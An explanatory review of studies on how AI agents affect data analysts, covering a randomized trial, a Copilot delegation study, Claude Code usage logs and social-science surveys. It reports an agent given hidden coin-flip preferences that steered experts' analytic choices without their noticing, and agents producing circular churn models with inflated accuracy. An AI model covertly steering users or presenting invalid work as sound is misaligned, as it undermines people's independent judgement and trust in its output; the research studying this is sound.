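Studies of people who analyse data with agents differ in how well they can show the effects of using an agent. Randomized trials assign participants to treatments by chance, so a large difference in results almost certainly comes from the treatment. In surveys and usage logs, people have chosen whether and how to use an agent, so a difference in results may only reflect differences between the people.

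### An agent with a randomly chosen opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice, but the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026). Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, and Herdağdelen is in its fellowship programme.

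The participants were 50 people who practise causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. Each played the chief analyst of a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. Farms had chosen whether to enrol. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, give a confidence interval, and recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

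The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison between farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
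| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

Such choices can determine the recommendation. Suppose the service raises output by 2% on a farm that produces 900 tonnes and by 10% on a farm that produces 100 tonnes. If the two farms are weighted equally, the average gain is (2 + 10) / 2 = 6%, well above the board's threshold. If they are weighted by production, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8%, which is below the threshold.

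For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the agent received its side through hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that these instructions also required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody told the participants about the coin flips, and none of them suspected that the agent's opinions had been set in advance.

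On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If its opinion had made no difference, they would have done so about 50% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues express the effect as the difference in how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative:

0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

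Participants' own habits and preferences can't explain a gap this large, because the coin flips paid no attention to them.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other one, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. In more than three-quarters of the decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers think many participants had not yet formed a view.

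### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent's opinion had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +35 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The agent also seemed to make people more likely, by 23 points, to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was inconclusive too (p = 0.110).

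Even so, the participants may not have controlled the recommendation. In a further analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If an agent steers an analyst towards weighting farms by production, the analyst will see a gain below the threshold and may conclude that the service should end without the agent arguing for it.

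The 82% figure is less certain than the 86% because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and had only about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of preferences.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started, which weakens its protection against selective reporting. The delay probably matters little for the 72-point effect, which almost any sensible measure would have detected, but it matters more for a borderline result such as the 17-point one.

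### Persuaded or just going along

When the participants later justified their choices in writing, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of the participants, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

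Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the participants or they simply went along with it. Analysts might later repeat the agent's argument because it convinced them, or because they had accepted the suggestion without much thought and had no other argument available. The trial can't separate these explanations because the agent always gave reasons with its preference. A further group whose agent stated a preference without reasons would have helped.

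In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like going along with the agent. But the agent also made it hard to weigh both sides, because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option", and it did not deceive anyone.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. But readers may take a signed recommendation as evidence of the analyst's independent judgement, and agreement between several analysts as stronger evidence than it is. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Analysts who all use that agent could therefore agree because it tends to make the same choices. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

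The agent's influence on people did not vary reliably with their research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But with only 50 participants, the trial could have missed moderate differences. Almost a third of the participants had two years or less of professional experience in analysis, and the participants were new to farming as a subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure productivity.

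Experts also fail to notice much simpler influences. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. Those prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the house's features and their own judgement.

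The trial used one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides, so 86% is not an estimate of how often analysts follow agents in general. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner, who analyses data himself, proposes a standing instruction for the agent to point out each choice and explain why an analyst might choose differently. The trial tested none of these remedies.

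### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The agent may also have prevented mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison was not randomized. All 50 people in the trial had the agent, and the coin flips determined only what it favoured. The people who worked without it were a separate group of 11, who may have been less skilled or less motivated, or may have worked under different conditions. That group was also so small that one analysis more or fewer would have changed its 55% figure (six of 11) by nine percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but the comparison can't show how much of it the agent caused.

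It is still plausible that the agent both reduced errors and settled most of the choices. A model that writes correct code for either weighting of the farms can prevent a programming mistake and still influence which weighting the analyst uses. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice that influence, because neither weighting is wrong.

### Twenty professionals and a missing column

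In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) let people choose how to use an agent, whereas the farm trial gave everyone the same kind of help and varied the agent's opinions. They recruited 20 employees of a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens and their exchanges with the agent.

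The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Applicants normally had several days and no AI, but participants in the study had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and present it in a notebook. The task description stated that the data did not record whether anyone had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for the missing column and consider what a model based on it could show.

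When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt, it produced a circular solution. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as a "leaver", then trains a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings with managers. The model will be almost perfectly accurate because it only has to rediscover the agent's own rule, but this accuracy doesn't measure how well it predicts who actually leaves. In the researchers' trials, the agent's circular models had reported accuracies of about 0.90 or higher.

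Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw, which none of those 11 participants noticed. Four of them were experts by the researchers' measure, which combined self-reported experience, confidence and use of data-science skills. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

Ma and colleagues scored each notebook for completeness (how much of the required work it contained) and validity (how well it avoided four kinds of mistake). They scored participants' understanding separately, with questions such as what the substitute column consisted of and which columns the model used. A language model generated the initial notebook scores, and two researchers checked them and corrected 15 of 160, mostly because the language model had missed the same circularity as the participants.

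The researchers also rated how much control each person kept, on a scale from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the person is fully involved). People who kept more control finished less of the task (rank correlation −0.59, p = 0.006) but understood more of it (+0.73, p = 0.001). One designer sent only two prompts in the whole session, first pasting in the task description and then asking the agent whether the result met the requirements. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer scored zero for understanding.

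The evidence on validity is weaker. The paper's summary says that people who delegated more were also likelier to produce invalid solutions, and the averages do point that way:

| How participants reviewed the agent's work | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 33% | 79% | 52% |
| Asked questions | 6 | 17% | 46% | 53% |
| Gave critical guidance | 4 | 100% | 16% | 62% |

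But the difference between 52% and 62% is based on only a few notebooks. In a related comparison, participants with high understanding scored 62% for validity and those with low understanding scored 51%, but the difference was not significant. People who worked slowly may also have had an advantage in the scoring, because the researchers did not score a notebook on items such as model circularity if it never reached the modelling stage.

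### What expertise changed

On average, experts answered 51% of the understanding questions correctly and novices answered 22%. No novice scored above 60%. The experts' notebooks also scored a little higher for validity, 59% against 50%, but were less complete. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One divided the work among three sub-agents, did not look at their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

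The experts who did well explored the data themselves and gave the agent one part of the problem at a time. One of them, who understood everything about the model but completed only an eighth of the notebook, said that building a whole analysis with AI makes it hard to return to later. Someone who has explored the columns themselves knows where to look when a result seems odd.

Novices had fewer ways to supervise the agent. One kept reading its output but admitted being unable to "pick out issues". Two others had agents check the work. One of them asked whether it met the requirements, and the other had agents criticise each other. Their notebooks were both complete but still contained the circular model.

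Participants who were comfortable delegating to the agent ended up more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid. Before starting, participants had rated themselves on the five-point scale of control. Novices' ratings averaged about one point higher than the researchers' later ratings of them, while experts' ratings nearly matched. These self-ratings described participants' usual work, so some people may have behaved differently on an unfamiliar task. Even so, participants' own accounts were an unreliable measure of the agent's role, as in the farm trial.

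Everyone had the same task, agent, model and time limit, so those can't explain the differences between participants. But participants decided for themselves how much to delegate. Those who knew little about data science often delegated because they didn't know what else to do, and they would probably have understood less of the analysis anyway, so the study can't show that delegating reduced their understanding. The 30-minute limit probably also made it harder to both finish the analysis and understand it. Careful participants might have done both in the several days that applicants normally get.

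Ma and colleagues used a convenience sample from one company and present their results as hypotheses for larger studies. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and its Copilot agent.

### Who plans and who carries out the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people in much less detail. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

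On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each message from the user led to around ten actions by Claude. The sessions covered all kinds of work, and only 13% mainly produced analysis or prose. That share rose from about 10% to 20% over the seven months.

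The 70% figure and the farm trial, where the agent's preferences decided most of the choices, seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The figure comes from transcripts, which show only who appeared to make a decision, whereas the trial measured what caused it. If an agent recommends yield per hectare and the analyst replies "yes, use that", the classifier might reasonably attribute the decision to the analyst. Finding out whether the analyst would have chosen differently with another agent requires changing the agent's recommendation, as the trial did with coin flips. The trial also concentrated on choices with no clear answer, which may be rare in ordinary programming.

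The model also rated each user's expertise in the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. This expertise is separate from programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when specifying the rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

More expert users set off more work with each message, an average of 12 actions compared with five for novices, and 3,200 words of output compared with 600. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the tasks and the users. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-level scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to

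1.09<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.41 and 1.13<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.63,

or about 41% more actions and 63% more output, instead of more than twice as many actions and five times the output.

Expertise was also linked to success. These rates, too, are adjusted for differences in the work and the users:

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
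| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Occupation mattered less, with people in software-related jobs reaching verified success in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

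Verified success required the model to judge that the user had achieved their goal, plus at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. A wrong analysis could still meet this standard. Novices are less likely than experts to notice a silent error and may confirm a wrong answer, so the true gap between the two groups in data analysis might be wider than these figures show.

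The measures could also exaggerate the gap, because the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts. A user who states exactly what to check makes it easier for a classifier to find evidence of success. Anthropic compared similar sessions to reduce the effect of differences between users, but it could adjust only for differences it could measure. It didn't observe whether anyone used the results later, and it excluded automated sessions that ran without a user. It was also studying its own product, and outsiders can't easily check findings based on its users' transcripts.

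### What social scientists do with agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That second share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Junior researchers used agents more than tenured professors, and people with typically male names used them about twice as often as people with typically female names.

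Among agent users, 97% had AI write code to analyse data, as did 77% of the researchers who used AI without agents. Only a third of all AI users had it draft text.

Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers in the same field and at the same career stage. They also reported starting about 10% more empirical projects, but not submitting more papers to journals. These differences don't show that agents made researchers more productive, because ambitious researchers may both publish more and try new tools sooner. The sample was also not representative. Anthropic had recruited people for a study that offered access to its paid service, so respondents were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. They also reported their own output.

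Anthropic then ran a randomised trial, which avoids the bias that arises when researchers choose for themselves whether to use agents. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company randomly assigned 400 social scientists who had not adopted coding agents to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, then followed them and a control group for six months. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the study recruited 1,208 researchers in the United States and Canada, including 248 who already used agents and whom Anthropic followed separately.

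The researchers who received access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They did not submit or post significantly more papers, and their work scored no better for quality. The existing users, by contrast, again produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader rated it more highly. This is most likely because they were already more productive. But they had also had more practice, so the trial doesn't rule out larger benefits for people who have used agents for longer.

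The trial measured the effect of offering access, which is smaller than the effect of using an agent if many people ignore the offer or use AI anyway:

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Access raised the use of AI for analysis by only seven percentage points. Regular use of agents among the social scientists in the study doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October, so some of the control group may have started using them on their own.

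The largest difference was in robustness checks, where a researcher repeats an analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. More checks can expose a fragile finding, but they can also give a researcher more results to select from. The absence of extra papers is hard to interpret too after six months, because social science projects often take longer than that to reach a journal.
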